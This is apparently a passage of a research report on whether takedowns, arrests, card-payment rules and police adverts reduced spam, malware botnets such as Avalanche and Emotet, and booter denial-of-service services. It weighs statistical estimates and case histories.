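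The spam trap does not show this. Spammers may have used their machines to send other kinds of spam instead. Securelist's *Spam and phishing reports* describe a switch to malicious attachments and to advertisements for fake designer goods, cheap software and pornography. That would reduce pharmacy spam while leaving the number of spam-sending machines about the same. It would not explain why a count of messages gave the same results, so the trap may also have missed much of SpamIt's mail.

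In late October, the Moscow police announced that they were investigating Igor Gusev, whom they described as a central figure in SpamIt. His lawyer denied that he owned SpamIt or had sent spam. Help Net Security's *Alleged spam kingpin under investigation* reports that the investigation began on 21 September, six days before SpamIt stopped operating, and that the operators were probably worried about the police. But it also reports that the closure was announced two weeks before the shutdown, which was before the investigation began.

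According to leaked chats, the decision came earlier still. KrebsOnSecurity (2011) published a translated conversation of 28 August 2010 between Gusev and Dmitry Stupin, his alleged partner. Gusev believed that Pavel Vrublevsky, a former business partner, had given SpamIt's customer database, with its 900,000 records, to the American authorities. He thought one proven sale was enough for a five-year sentence. He also mentioned a man whom police had just arrested at Nice airport on American charges of trading in stolen card details. Stupin argued that closing would make them a lower priority for prosecutors. "There is probability, and we can either increase or decrease it," he wrote. His reasoning is close to Becker's model of the decision to offend.

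Gusev and Stupin gave up little profit by closing SpamIt, however. Stupin calculated that the business held $800,000 and owed $1.25 million to advertisers and suppliers. Payment processing had become unreliable, and SpamIt had reportedly lost the ability to take MasterCard payments in December 2009 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2010). Gusev was reluctant to lose the income, but Stupin thought the project was failing anyway.

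The Russian authorities worried them much less. In a January 2010 chat that KrebsOnSecurity (2011) published, Gusev had just learned that he was under investigation in Russia and proposed buying protection by sponsoring the national volleyball federation for 10 million roubles (about $350,000), plus another $150,000 in cash. SpamIt kept running for more than eight months after that. In the August conversation, Gusev planned to return to Russia and arrange a criminal case against himself there, presumably to protect himself from an American one.

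According to the article about the January chat, the Russian charges of October 2010 forced SpamIt to close, but SpamIt had closed a month earlier, so the Moscow investigation probably did not trigger the closure. If the chats are authentic, fear of American prosecution probably contributed, along with debts and payment problems. Gusev would not confirm that they were authentic. He and Vrublevsky had each accused the other of paying officials to bring cases, so someone may have had a motive to edit the logs.

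If the logs are genuine, SpamIt is the clearest example among these cases of people leaving the spam business because they feared arrest. The fear affected the owners but not the spammers they paid. As the closure approached, members of SpamIt's private forum were discussing which other pharmacy programmes to join.

### Bredolab: a seizure and an arrest

Dutch police moved against the Bredolab botnet a month after SpamIt closed. Dutch companies hosting at least 143 of its control servers disconnected them as Armenian police arrested Georg Avanesov, the botnet's alleged operator. Dutch internet providers also redirected customers with infected computers to a page that helped them remove the software. KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reported that Avanesov allegedly earned up to $139,000 a month by renting out the botnet, and that he seemed to have found many of his clients through SpamIt.

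This was the most complete of the twelve operations because it removed both the machines and their operator. The police reported 30 million infected computers, but Michel van Eeten, later a co-author of the spam-trap study, argued in a comment on the article that the counting method probably inflated the total tenfold.

The fall of 17.2% after six weeks could be due to the seizure, the arrest, the closure of SpamIt or a decline that was already under way. Kaspersky's *Law Enforcement Agencies Help Halve Spam in 2010* (2011), by contrast, credits the police with halving spam between mid-August and the last week of October. Bredolab's servers went offline only in that last week, so their loss can explain little of the drop. Kaspersky, which sells security software, also credited earlier action against two other botnets and the proceedings against the pharmacy programmes. By its own figures,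 spam was back at its September level by late January 2011.

### Rustock and Grum: the largest botnets

Rustock sent more spam than any other botnet in 2010, but its output collapsed months before anyone seized its servers. Researchers at the security firm M86 saw its spam plunge after SpamIt closed, and from Christmas it sent less than 0.5% of the world's spam. M86 later found the infected computers still active, generating fake clicks on advertisements to earn money from the advertisers. They returned to pharmacy spam around 10 January, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2011). Rustock's operators had nearly stopped sending spam for a few weeks without losing any machines, most likely because a major customer had gone.

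Microsoft led the takedown of Rustock in March 2011, which Edwards and colleagues describe as a law enforcement seizure without an arrest. They estimate a fall of 20.2% in the first week and 13.9% after six weeks. But the Coreflood operation followed a month later, and they estimate a rise of 13.8% six weeks after it. Because the two periods overlap, it is impossible to tell how much of the Rustock takedown's effect remained by the end of May.

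Other estimates are more favorable to the takedown. CircleID's *Spam Levels Still Lower a Year After Rustock* reports estimates by the security company Commtouch of about 150 billion spam messages a day just before the takedown and 94 billion a day in early 2012. Rustock had been sending about 30 billion a day, so even its permanent loss would explain only a little over half of the drop. Commtouch also credited other takedowns and more prosecutions of spammers.

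Terry Zink, who wrote the CircleID article, points out that spam had been falling since a peak in May 2010, ten months before the seizure. He thinks some spammers had moved to social networks and that successful takedowns had pushed others into smaller campaigns, which attract less attention and more often try to infect the recipient's computer. If he is right, the takedowns helped reduce the volume of spam but made what remained more dangerous.

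The Grum botnet was taken down without police involvement. By the highest estimate, it was sending a third of the world's spam in July 2012. KrebsOnSecurity (2012) describes how the security firm FireEye asked hosting companies to disconnect Grum's command servers. A Dutch company agreed. A Russian response team replied that the addresses were not Russian, so FireEye went to the company that connected the Russian provider to the rest of the internet, and that company cut off 256 addresses. Hosting companies in Panama followed. The operators set up replacement servers in Ukraine, but those soon went offline too. Dutch police corrected press reports that gave them part of the credit.

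The takedown cut the number of Grum addresses that Spamhaus saw sending spam each day from about 120,000 to 21,505, a drop of 82%. Yet the spam trap recorded only an 11.3% fall in worldwide spam-sending addresses in the first week and a 49.4% rise after six weeks. Part of that rise may have been unrelated to Grum, since Symantec had already noticed spam's share of email rising gradually since April, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *PharmaLeaks* (2012). Other botnets may also have taken over Grum's customers. Nobody had caught Grum's operator, who was free to start again.

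### Filters, card payments and the longer decline

If single takedowns had such short effects, something else probably drove the years-long decline. Edwards and colleagues used their model to find the dates when the behaviour of spam changed most, which were December 2010 and June 2012. They then looked for events that might explain each change.

They suggest better filtering as the explanation for the first date. Google and other companies had used filters that adapt in real time since as early as 2006, and there is evidence that these filters pushed spammers towards more expensive methods, such as breaking into ordinary people's email accounts. In early 2011, filters were strict enough to block some legitimate bulk mail. However, a filter at Google does not stop an infected computer from sending messages to a spam trap. It can reduce the trap's count only indirectly, by making spam less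 profitable so that fewer people send it. That could take years, which might explain the gap between 2006 and 2010, but it also makes the date weak evidence of what caused the decline. Microsoft attributed the decline in 2011 to both filtering and the takedowns of two botnets, Rustock and Cutwail.

The second date has a more specific explanation. In May 2011, researchers showed that a handful of banks processed most of the payments for goods advertised in spam. Visa then tightened its rules for merchants. Seven months after it announced them, spammers were complaining that they could not find reliable card processing, and Symantec reported a large drop in pharmacy spam in 2012. This fits the SpamIt chats, in which the partners worried about payment processing almost as much as about prison. Stricter card rules reduce spam income for every seller who depends on the same banks, without anyone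 having to identify the sellers.

Edwards and colleagues conclude that other measures, not botnet takedowns, were probably the main cause of the overall decline in spam. Their results support this for the immediate effect of each takedown, but are less informative about slower effects of police work, because the model extends only six weeks ahead. If several years of arrests and seizures gradually made spam a less attractive career, that effect would appear in the general decline, mixed with the effects of filters and card rules. The first turning point, in December 2010, came less than three months after SpamIt closed and less than two months after the arrest in Yerevan, so fear of arrest could explain its timing about as well as filters could.

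Like an arrest rate, the spam trap's count also leaves out anyone who read about Avanesov's arrest and decided not to build a botnet.

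## What lasted after Avalanche, Emotet and later malware networks were taken down?

The spam measurements covered only six weeks after each takedown, which is too short to show whether a network stays down. The larger malware networks of the next decade give a longer view. Police took down Avalanche in November 2016, Emotet in January 2021 and Qakbot in August 2023, and since May 2024 they have hit a series of others under the name Operation Endgame. Avalanche did not come back, but Emotet and Qakbot returned within a year, and several of the Endgame targets have also returned. Avalanche was also the case with the most prominent arrest, but that arrest may not explain why the network stayed down, because a court released the alleged organiser two days later and he stayed free for almost 15 months.

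### What the networks sold

Avalanche was a hosting service for criminals, who need servers that stay online despite complaints. A domain name normally leads to the network address of one server, which a hosting company can switch off. Godinho's *On the Move* describes a way around this called fast flux, in which the domain leads to a set of addresses that the operators replace every few minutes. The machines at those addresses only pass traffic on, so the criminals lose little when one is shut down. Avalanche used double fast flux, in which the operators also keep changing the addresses of the name servers, the machines that tell other computers where to find a domain.

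More than 200 criminals used Avalanche, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GozNym Cyber-Criminal Network Operating Out of Europe Targeting American Entities Dismantled*. They ran over 20 kinds of malware on it, including ransomware and programs that steal banking passwords, and recruited people to launder the proceeds. The department's *Avalanche Network Dismantled in International Cyber Operation* (2016) estimates up to 500,000 infected computers a day and losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, though exact calculation is difficult.

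Emotet began in 2014 as malware for stealing banking details and spread through emails with infected Word documents. Once inside one computer, it spread to others on the same network. Its operators then sold access to the infected computers to other criminals, who installed their own software on them. The buyers included the people behind TrickBot, another botnet, and Ryuk, a type of ransomware (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). A North Carolina school district infected with Emotet in 2017 lost its network for about two weeks, at a cost of more than $1.4 million.

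Many gangs depended on each of these suppliers, so a takedown could hurt all of them at once, but it could also just send them to a competitor.

### Avalanche: taking the domain names

The German investigation began in 2012, after a wave of ransomware. Investigators planned to strike in 2015 but waited until late 2016 so that they could first identify the perpetrators, according to Eurojust's *Operation Avalanche* (2017). Meanwhile, Avalanche's users were sending more than a million harmful emails a week. By late 2016, investigators had identified 16 suspected leaders and obtained warrants for seven, according to Staatsanwaltschaft Verden's *Polizei und Staatsanwaltschaft zerschlagen Strukturen für massenhafte Angriffe auf Online-Banking-Kunden* (2016), a handout from the prosecutors who led the case. The prosecutors expected that some suspects would never face a German court, for lack of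 extradition treaties.

In the operation against Avalanche on 30 November 2016, police supported by 30 countries arrested five people, searched 37 premises and confiscated 39 servers. Hosting companies switched off another 221 after investigators complained. The prosecutors knew that this alone would not be enough, because the network's remaining servers took over the work of any part that was disabled.

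The domain names were the harder problem. Much of the malware used a domain generation algorithm, a formula that each infected computer uses to produce a long list of names, which it tries until one works. The criminals also know the formula and can regain control by registering just one name on the list, so defenders have to block them all. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute calculated the names that the malware would try over the following year. *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018), by Shadowserver, a non-profit group that helped to run the operation, gives the total as 832,000 names in 57 jurisdictions. Courts ordered some of the blocks, and where no court could, the registries that manage domain names cooperated voluntarily. Some countries did not allow police to seize a name that nobody had registered yet, but Eurojust's adviser pointed out that the names would exist by the day of the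 operation.

The partners then blocked the domain names or redirected them to their own servers, known as sinkholes. When an infected computer connects, the sinkhole records its IP address. The authorities pass the address to the internet provider, which warns the customer because only it can identify them. The malware stays on the computer until the owner removes it, and the criminals can control it again if they get hold of a domain name it accepts commands from.

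The partners therefore had to renew the block every year, and they did so in 2017 and 2018, bringing the total to more than 2.4 million domain names. In 2017 they added Andromeda, a much larger botnet, so the number of addresses connecting to the sinkholes rose from about 100,000 a day to 1.3 million. They had missed one Russian domain, and when Shadowserver bought it in August 2018, over two million more addresses started connecting. A criminal who bought the domain first might have gained control of those machines.

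The police action against Avalanche removed the criminals' control, but two years later much of the malware was still in place because owners were slow to clean their computers. In Germany, where providers sent out warnings, infections linked to Avalanche had fallen to about 40% of the original figure by November 2017, according to *"Avalanche" botnet infrastructure*, a page by the country's cyber security agency, the BSI. Worldwide, about 1.6 million IP addresses a day were still contacting the sinkholes in December 2018, mostly because of Andromeda. The number of infected computers may have been different, because providers reassign addresses.

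### Avalanche: the man who got away

Ukrainian police put the organisation at 27 people, ten of them Ukrainian, according to the news agency UNIAN. They arrested the alleged organiser, Hennadiy Kapkanov, in Poltava after he shot through his apartment door with an assault rifle. He disappeared after a court there released him on 2 December. The court released him because prosecutors had not made a proper case for detention, according to Kyiv Post's *Poltava court releases cyber-criminal suspect*.

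Ukrainian police found Avalanche's alleged mastermind in Kyiv on 25 February 2018, carrying a passport in another name, according to Miller's *Ukraine Rearrests Alleged Mastermind Of Global Cybercrime Gang*. A ministry spokesman believed that he had been in the country all along. By August 2021, investigators had completed the pre-trial investigation and the accused faced up to 12 years in prison, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Investigators of the National Police have completed a pre-trial investigation* (2021).

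He was free to rebuild the service while in hiding, but there is no sign that Avalanche resumed. One explanation is that the police had made rebuilding pointless, because the infected computers were connecting to sinkholes and a new Avalanche would have had to start without them. Another is that a service that advertises for customers is hard to run while hiding from the police of 30 countries. In that case, his arrest may have reduced crime even though it did not keep him in custody. The record is not enough to separate the two explanations, because both applied over the same 15 months.

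The police also pursued Avalanche's customers, with mixed results. Avalanche hosted GozNym, malware that stole banking passwords and whose users tried to take an estimated $100 million. According to SecurityWeek, a Georgian court sentenced the GozNym group's leader to seven years and his assistant to five, though the assistant would serve only one. A Bulgarian member pleaded guilty in Pittsburgh. Five Russians charged in the United States remained free, including the developer who leased out the software. One of them had been arrested in Sri Lanka at American request but fled to Russia while on bail.

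Criminals could still buy hosting like Avalanche's after the takedown. Godinho followed a rival fast-flux network through 2024 and linked it to a botnet known since at least 2016. The network used 193 domains and 2,960 IP addresses, most of them apparently home internet connections. Its heaviest identified user was SmokeLoader, malware that installs other malware and is also among the 20 families listed in Shadowserver's *Avalanche* (2016). SmokeLoader's users may have moved from one host to the other or used both all along, but the loss of Avalanche did not stop the malware. Other hosts sell the same technique for $200 to $700 a month, and an official advisory, IC3's *Fast Flux* (2025), describes one criminal host that promotes it as a way to keep customers off blocklists.

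### Emotet: an update from the police

Emotet's operators ran several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of the network from the inside and redirected infected computers to police machines.

Police also used Emotet's own update system, through which infected computers regularly fetched new versions of the malware. They replaced the malware on the servers they had reached with their own file, which the computers downloaded at the next scheduled update. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* explains that this file cut a computer off from Emotet's administrators but left alone any other malware that Emotet had installed. It therefore did not protect victims from buyers to whom the group had already sold access. Investigators had found about 1.6 million infected computers between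 April 2020 and mid-January 2021, about 45,000 of them in the United States. In late April 2021, a module built by Germany's federal police removed Emotet from the infected machines, according to Tech Newsday's *Emotet Malware Removed Worldwide By Law Enforcement Agencies* (2021).

Police cleaned the infected computers this time, which the Avalanche operation never did, but they had less success catching the people behind Emotet. Neither the European nor the American announcement mentions an arrest, and other accounts conflict. OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reports that Ukrainian police identified two participants, ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET* reports that they arrested two, and CyberScoop's *Law enforcement delivers final blow to Emotet* refers to the arrest of several operators. Whichever is right, the leaders seem to have escaped. In 2024 police were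 still asking the public to help identify the man they believed had run Emotet, who called himself Odd.

Emotet's operators could afford to replace the servers they lost, but they could not quickly replace 1.6 million infected computers. Britain's National Crime Agency, which Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021) quotes, found that the group had moved $10.5 million through a single virtual currency platform in two years and had spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure, about 5% of the money moved. Some of the $10.5 million may have been passing through rather than profit, but the group could still have paid for new servers many times over.

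In mid-November 2021, ten months after the takedown, TrickBot's operators helped the group by starting to install Emotet on computers they already controlled. Emotet had earlier been used to install TrickBot. TrickBot was available because it had survived a takedown attempt in 2020, when Microsoft and the US military's Cyber Command acted against it. CyberScoop noted its return within months.

The new Emotet was much smaller. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines by March 2022, compared with 1.6 million before the takedown. The 2022 count covers a shorter period, so monthly rates are a fairer comparison. Emotet infected roughly 170,000 machines a month before the takedown and 34,000 after it returned, about a fifth as many, though the two counting methods may not be comparable. Godinho found a domain that Emotet had used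 in 2022 but describes the malware as no longer active. It faded without a second takedown of its servers, which shows that malware networks can also disappear for other reasons.

At its earlier rate, Emotet would have infected roughly another 1.7 million computers during the ten months it was gone. Nobody has measured what share of those infections rival malware caused instead. If it was three-quarters, a hypothetical figure, the takedown would still have spared more than 400,000 computers.

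### Qakbot and Operation Endgame

Qakbot's operators also sold ransomware groups access to infected computers. In August 2023 American and European police took over its servers and sent more than 700,000 infected computers a file that uninstalled the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of more than $8.6 million in cryptocurrency and called the takedown the largest U.S.-led operation of its kind. The police made no arrests. That December, Microsoft reported a small new campaign of Qakbot emails. In May 2025 American prosecutors charged a man with leading the group and alleged that he had turned to other ways of breaking into computers after the takedown, but he was in Moscow, out of their reach.

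Operation Endgame turned such one-off takedowns into a campaign. The table lists its main phases, based on Europol's announcements for 2024 and 2025 and press accounts for 2026.

| Phase | Main targets | Infrastructure | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot, IcedID | Over 100 servers, 2,000 domains | Four arrests; eight fugitives on the EU's most-wanted list |
| May 2025 | DanaBot, Qakbot, Bumblebee, TrickBot | About 300 servers, 650 domains | Warrants for 20 people |
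| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | Over 1,000 servers, 20 domains | One arrest, in Greece |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains | No arrests reported; Microsoft sued alleged operators |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains | No arrests reported |

Police have seized hundreds of servers but arrested only one or two people at a time, in Armenia, Ukraine and Greece. Many of the other suspects were Russian, and Team Cymru's *Inside DanaBot's Infrastructure* traces the likely management of DanaBot to home internet connections in Novosibirsk. A warrant for someone there does more to name them publicly than to get them arrested.

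Several targets were soon back. Bumblebee and TrickBot appear in the lists for both 2024 and 2025, so some part of each was left to take down a year later. Researchers found a new version of DanaBot in November 2025, six months after police had disrupted it. Godinho (2025) shows a SmokeLoader domain that dates from 16 May 2025, almost a year after the malware's takedown. SmokeLoader's makers sell it to other criminals, however, so a customer with an old copy may have registered the domain.

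StealC, malware that steals saved passwords, was targeted twice in five months. In June 2026, researchers used a flaw in the control panel that StealC's customers rely on, and participating authorities and companies froze more than €41 million in cryptocurrency across that whole phase of Operation Endgame, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026). The November phase took another 102 StealC servers, as Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) reports. Those servers may have been new, which would mean StealC's operators or customers had rebuilt within months, or the police may have missed them in June, in which case the network never went down completely.

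The Endgame teams also removed malicious code from 14,971 websites that spread SocGholish, a program disguised as a browser update, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting 'cybercrime-as-a-service' networks* (2026). Criminals cannot undo this cleanup just by renting a new server. Many of the sites belonged to small businesses such as restaurants and garages. Like the victims of Emotet, these owners benefited even if the criminals stayed free, although a site can be compromised again if its owner does not change the password or install updates.

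Police can also cut off a botnet with no central server. Computers infected with Sality passed orders directly to one another, as did those in GameOver Zeus, a botnet from the previous decade whose alleged author is in Russia. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that American and European authorities redirected Sality's machines on 31 August 2026, after work dating back to 2017. The operation made the operator's command channel useless without anyone having to catch him. It is too recent to tell whether he can rebuild.

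### Did catching the operators make the difference?

Five of these networks have a reasonably clear history after the takedown: Avalanche, Emotet, Qakbot, DanaBot and StealC. Only Avalanche stayed down, and it was also the only one whose takedown included the detention of an alleged leader. If exactly one of the five was going to stay down for reasons unrelated to arrests, there was still a one in five chance that it would be Avalanche, which is far too high to rule out coincidence. The evidence that the arrest mattered is weaker still because the alleged leader was out of custody for most of the relevant period.

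Avalanche also differed from the others in ways that could explain its end even if arrests had no effect. The partners blocked its domains again in each of the next two years, whereas the police struck Emotet's infrastructure once and then cleaned up. Avalanche was a service built from many connected parts, while malware is a program whose owner can keep a copy and release it again. Avalanche's customers could also move to other hosts, so there was less reason to revive it. To learn whether arrests help, defenders would need cases in which police caught the leaders of one malware network and, at about the same time, seized only the servers of a similar one.

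The arrest of the alleged author of VenomRAT, malware that gives an attacker remote control of a victim's computer, comes closest to a clean test of whether arrests help. ImmuniWeb's *Mutmaßlicher KimWolf Botnet Admin in den USA festgenommen und angeklagt* (2026) reports that police arrested him in Greece in November 2025 and that he had been extradited to France by May 2026. If VenomRAT attacks decline while DanaBot and StealC, whose leaders are free, recover, that would be some evidence that arrests help, although one more case would not settle much.

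These comparisons all count which names reappear, so they miss developers who write new malware or join another group. The man accused of leading Qakbot is alleged to have done roughly that. For the same reason, Avalanche's disappearance is weak evidence of what the people who ran it did next. German investigators had identified 16 suspected leaders by November 2016, and at least 11 were still free at the end of the day of the raids.

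## Which police actions reduced denial-of-service attacks sold as a service?

Booters allow a cleaner comparison than Avalanche, Emotet and the other malware networks, which differed too much from one another to show whether arrests or seizures did more. From 2016 to 2023, police arrested people who ran or used booters, seized domain names, pushed a forum into closing its booter market, bought warning adverts and opened fake booters. This all happened in one market, and researchers counted the attacks every week without depending on police records or victims' complaints. Attacks fell by about a third for two to three months after the two broadest actions of 2016 to 2018. No wave of arrests was followed by a measurable fall unless police took down a website at the same time.

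Customers of these services, known as booters, typically pay $10 to $20 a month. Many are teenagers, and most use the attacks to knock opponents out of online games. Booter operators whom researchers interviewed in 2014 were not worried about the police.

### Counting attacks with decoy machines

Many booters rely on reflection. The attacker sends a small request to a badly configured machine and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machine sends a much larger reply to the victim. Booters therefore scan the internet for machines that will reply. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre runs decoys that answer these scans but do not pass on the traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy in an attack, the decoy records the victim's address.

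Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used five years of these records. They counted an attack whenever a decoy received more than five packets aimed at the same victim, and ended it after 15 quiet minutes. They checked the result against the logs of Webstresser, once the largest booter. The decoys had recorded 97% of Webstresser's attacks by three common methods, but only a third of all its attacks that probably used reflection, mainly because they missed most attacks by one other method. The count is therefore a better measure of changes in the number of attacks than of the total.

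Many booters advertise a running total of their attacks, which provides a second source of data. Statistical tests showed no sign that the larger booters were inventing their weekly figures, although operators have a reason to exaggerate and one booter had started its counter at 150,000. The larger booters' figures also fell at the same times as the decoys' counts.

The researchers then modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, when growth was fairly steady. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary more than pure chance would allow:

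ln(expected attacks) = 10.289 + 0.010 × week + month effect + Easter effect + event effect

The coefficient of 0.010 means that attacks grew by about 1% a week, or 68% a year. As in the spam model, the event effect applies only in the weeks after an event. For the FBI's operation of December 2018 it is −0.393, so attacks were about 32% below the level the model predicts without the operation (e^−0.393 ≈ 0.675).

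### Five falls

The table shows every fall in attacks that the researchers found and the event they matched to it. The last column multiplies the size of each fall by its length to give the total reduction, measured in ordinary weeks' worth of attacks.

| Event | What the authorities did | Change | Length | Ordinary weeks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, October 2016 | FBI agent called the owner, who closed the booter market | −30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
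| vDOS, December 2017 | Sentencing of a British teenager | −24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Seizure and arrests | −21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai, October 2018 | Sentencing and other actions | −40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI operation, December 2018 | 15 domain names seized, three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

HackForums, a large English-language forum, had a section where booters advertised and customers compared them. Closing that section didn't disable any booters, but it made working ones harder to find. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members before it closed in April 2018, and sellers scattered to small chat channels.

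The FBI's operation probably prevented more attacks, because the model's trend put the usual weekly number at roughly three times its 2016 level. The operation took seven working booters offline at once, including two of the three largest. Their customers moved to smaller booters and sometimes overwhelmed them. The remaining large booter ended up with about 60% of the market. By the booters' own figures, growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The decoys recorded a flatter trend, but this may be only because booters were switching from reflection to botnet attacks, which the decoys cannot detect.

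Webstresser was the largest booter (a service that sells denial-of-service attacks) when police seized its domain and arrested its alleged administrators in four countries. Attacks began to fall only two weeks later. Attacks on Dutch targets rose by 146% for four weeks, presumably in revenge, since Dutch police had led the operation.

### Did the police cause the falls?

Collier and colleagues searched the data for periods when attacks dropped well below the prediction, then looked for events that might explain them. The spam researchers had instead started from a list of takedowns and measured what followed, including rises. Searching for falls first has two weaknesses. When many events happen in a period, a researcher looking for an explanation is likely to find one, and choosing the start and end of each fall to fit the data tends to exaggerate its size.

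The police probably caused some of the falls in attacks, but any one of them could be a coincidence. *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) lists twelve arrests, sentencings and takedowns in the period, apart from the adverts. The two weeks after each of them cover roughly 15% of the time the model spans, so a fall unrelated to the police would have about a 15% chance of landing in one of those windows. If five falls were all unrelated to the police, at least one would land there more than half the time, but all five would do so less than once in 10,000 times.

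The largest fall in attacks, which was matched to the Mirai sentencings, is the most likely to be a coincidence. Mirai was a botnet that knocked Twitter, Netflix and other sites offline in 2016. In September 2018 a court gave its three creators probation and community service, and in October one of them received six months' home confinement in a second case. Such mild sentences seem unlikely to have cut attacks by 40%, or to have cut them more in Poland than in the United States. Collier and colleagues suspected in 2021 that large booters had temporarily shut down for their own reasons. They also searched 236 chat channels used by booter customers and found no discussion of any sentencing.

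Differences between countries support the link between some other police actions and a fall in attacks. Most victims live in the same country as their attackers, because online games tend to match players by location. Attacks on American targets fell by 49% after the FBI's operation, but it had no effect on attacks in France, which has its own French-language booters.

Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same FBI operation independently. They bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what booter traffic looked like, then searched for it in five months of data from an internet exchange and two internet providers. They too found only a temporary reduction, and saw one booter quickly resume business under a new domain name. Collier and colleagues report that this reduction was smaller than the one in the decoy data, possibly because Kopp's group did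 not adjust for the season. If attacks normally rise by 20% over the holidays, a 32% fall from the expected level would be only an 18% fall from the month before.

### Arrests without takedowns

Police made 45 arrests in five campaigns, according to the 2021 paper. Three of the campaigns had no significant effect. In those three, police arrested 38 people: two alleged operators of vDOS, two alleged operators of another booter, LizardStresser, and 34 people in a multi-country operation against booter users in December 2016. The other seven arrests accompanied the Webstresser and FBI takedowns, so their effect cannot be separated from that of losing the websites.

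The arrests may have deepened or prolonged the fall in attacks that the model attributes to HackForums closing its booter market. The 34 arrests came in the sixth week after the closure, and the fall lasted 13 weeks, so the model would have counted any effect of the arrests as an effect of the closure. In Britain, where police arrested 12 people and sent out 30 warning notices, attacks fell by 48% for 15 weeks, more than in the world as a whole.

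Interviews with nine booter operators help explain why arrests would achieve little. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe, and smaller ones thought they were too unimportant to pursue. They assumed that anyone caught had made mistakes that they would avoid. One operator bought 70% of his attack capacity from other booters, mostly so he could refer the police to them. These beliefs fit the wider finding that punishment deters people mainly when they expect to be caught.

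Fear of arrest can also do damage. Mirai's author apparently published its source code in September 2016 because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, an attack using a Mirai botnet took Twitter and Netflix offline.

Collier and colleagues leave open whether a takedown needs arrests to reinforce it, but point out that an arrest should at least stop the same operator from reopening the next day.

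### Warnings in search results

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people aged 16 to 24 in the United Kingdom searched for booters, the services that sell denial-of-service attacks. The adverts carried the agency's branding and warned that these attacks are illegal. An officer told researchers that the agency could now reach young people when they first intended to attack someone.

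The researchers compared Britain with the United States, where the adverts did not appear. They scaled each country's attack count to equal 100 in June 2016 and fitted trend lines.

| Period | Slope, United Kingdom | Slope, United States |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2017 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| During the adverts | −0.1 | 6.8 |

Attacks in Britain stopped growing while American growth sped up slightly. British attacks stayed flat until August 2018, then rose sharply and resumed their growth. The adverts would explain why attacks levelled off instead of falling if they kept newcomers out, because existing customers had no need to search for a booter. Booters constantly need new customers, since most buy only a few attacks and then lose interest. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds.

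This is better evidence than the matched falls because the researchers knew in advance when and where the adverts would run, but it comes from one campaign in one country. A court also sentenced a British teenager over vDOS on 19 December 2017, close to the start of the adverts, although the drop in attacks on British targets after the sentencing lasted only three weeks. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed short-term results from similar police adverts in other European countries.

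Collier and colleagues think the British adverts undermined a common belief that booters are harmless and practically legal, and they do not regard the result as ordinary deterrence. Both explanations apply only to potential attackers who care what the law says or what the police might do.

### The takedowns of December 2022 and May 2023

On 14 December 2022, the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks), about half of the booters then operating. American authorities charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023, police seized 13 more domain names belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domain names in December.

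Vu and colleagues measured both waves with two networks of decoys, attack alerts from the security company Netscout and the booters' own totals. They report that the first wave reduced attacks by 20% to 40% for six weeks at most, and that the second had minimal effect. The following table shows their model's coefficients converted into percentages, with "n.s." marking changes that are not statistically significant.

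| Data | Christmas 2021 (no takedown) | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | −37% | −39% | +27% (n.s.) |
| AmpPot decoys | +24% (n.s.) | −43% | −33% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks (typical of booters) | −18% | −16% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | −20% | −1% (n.s.) | +3% (n.s.) |
| Booters' own totals | −9% (n.s.) | −13% | 0% (n.s.) |

The Christmas 2021 column weakens the case that the first wave reduced attacks. In the Cambridge data and Netscout's UDP figures, attacks fell about as much that Christmas, when police did nothing comparable, as they did in 2022. The model adjusts for the time of year, but it had data from only two Decembers and treated both as special events. Vu and colleagues accept that the measured fall may combine the takedown's effect with an ordinary Christmas dip, so it is an upper limit on what the police achieved. However, all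 four sources show a significant fall in 2022 and only two do in 2021, which supports a real effect.

The booters' own attack totals deserve particular caution because they came to about 55 million a week before the first wave, roughly a thousand times the number that the Cambridge decoys recorded.

Many booters came back quickly. Of the 48 hit in December, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under almost the same name. All 11 hit in May returned, half within 42 hours. Operators often told customers their new address on Telegram and added free days to subscriptions. The returning sites had 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks recovered within weeks. Customers may have moved to new booters or found other methods.

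The first wave covered several times as many booters as the FBI's operation four years earlier, but its effect was no larger and probably shorter. One likely reason is that the two biggest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks booters reported, survived both waves. In 2018 the FBI had closed two of the three largest. The number of websites seized is a poor measure of an operation's effect, because a few booters carry out most of the attacks.

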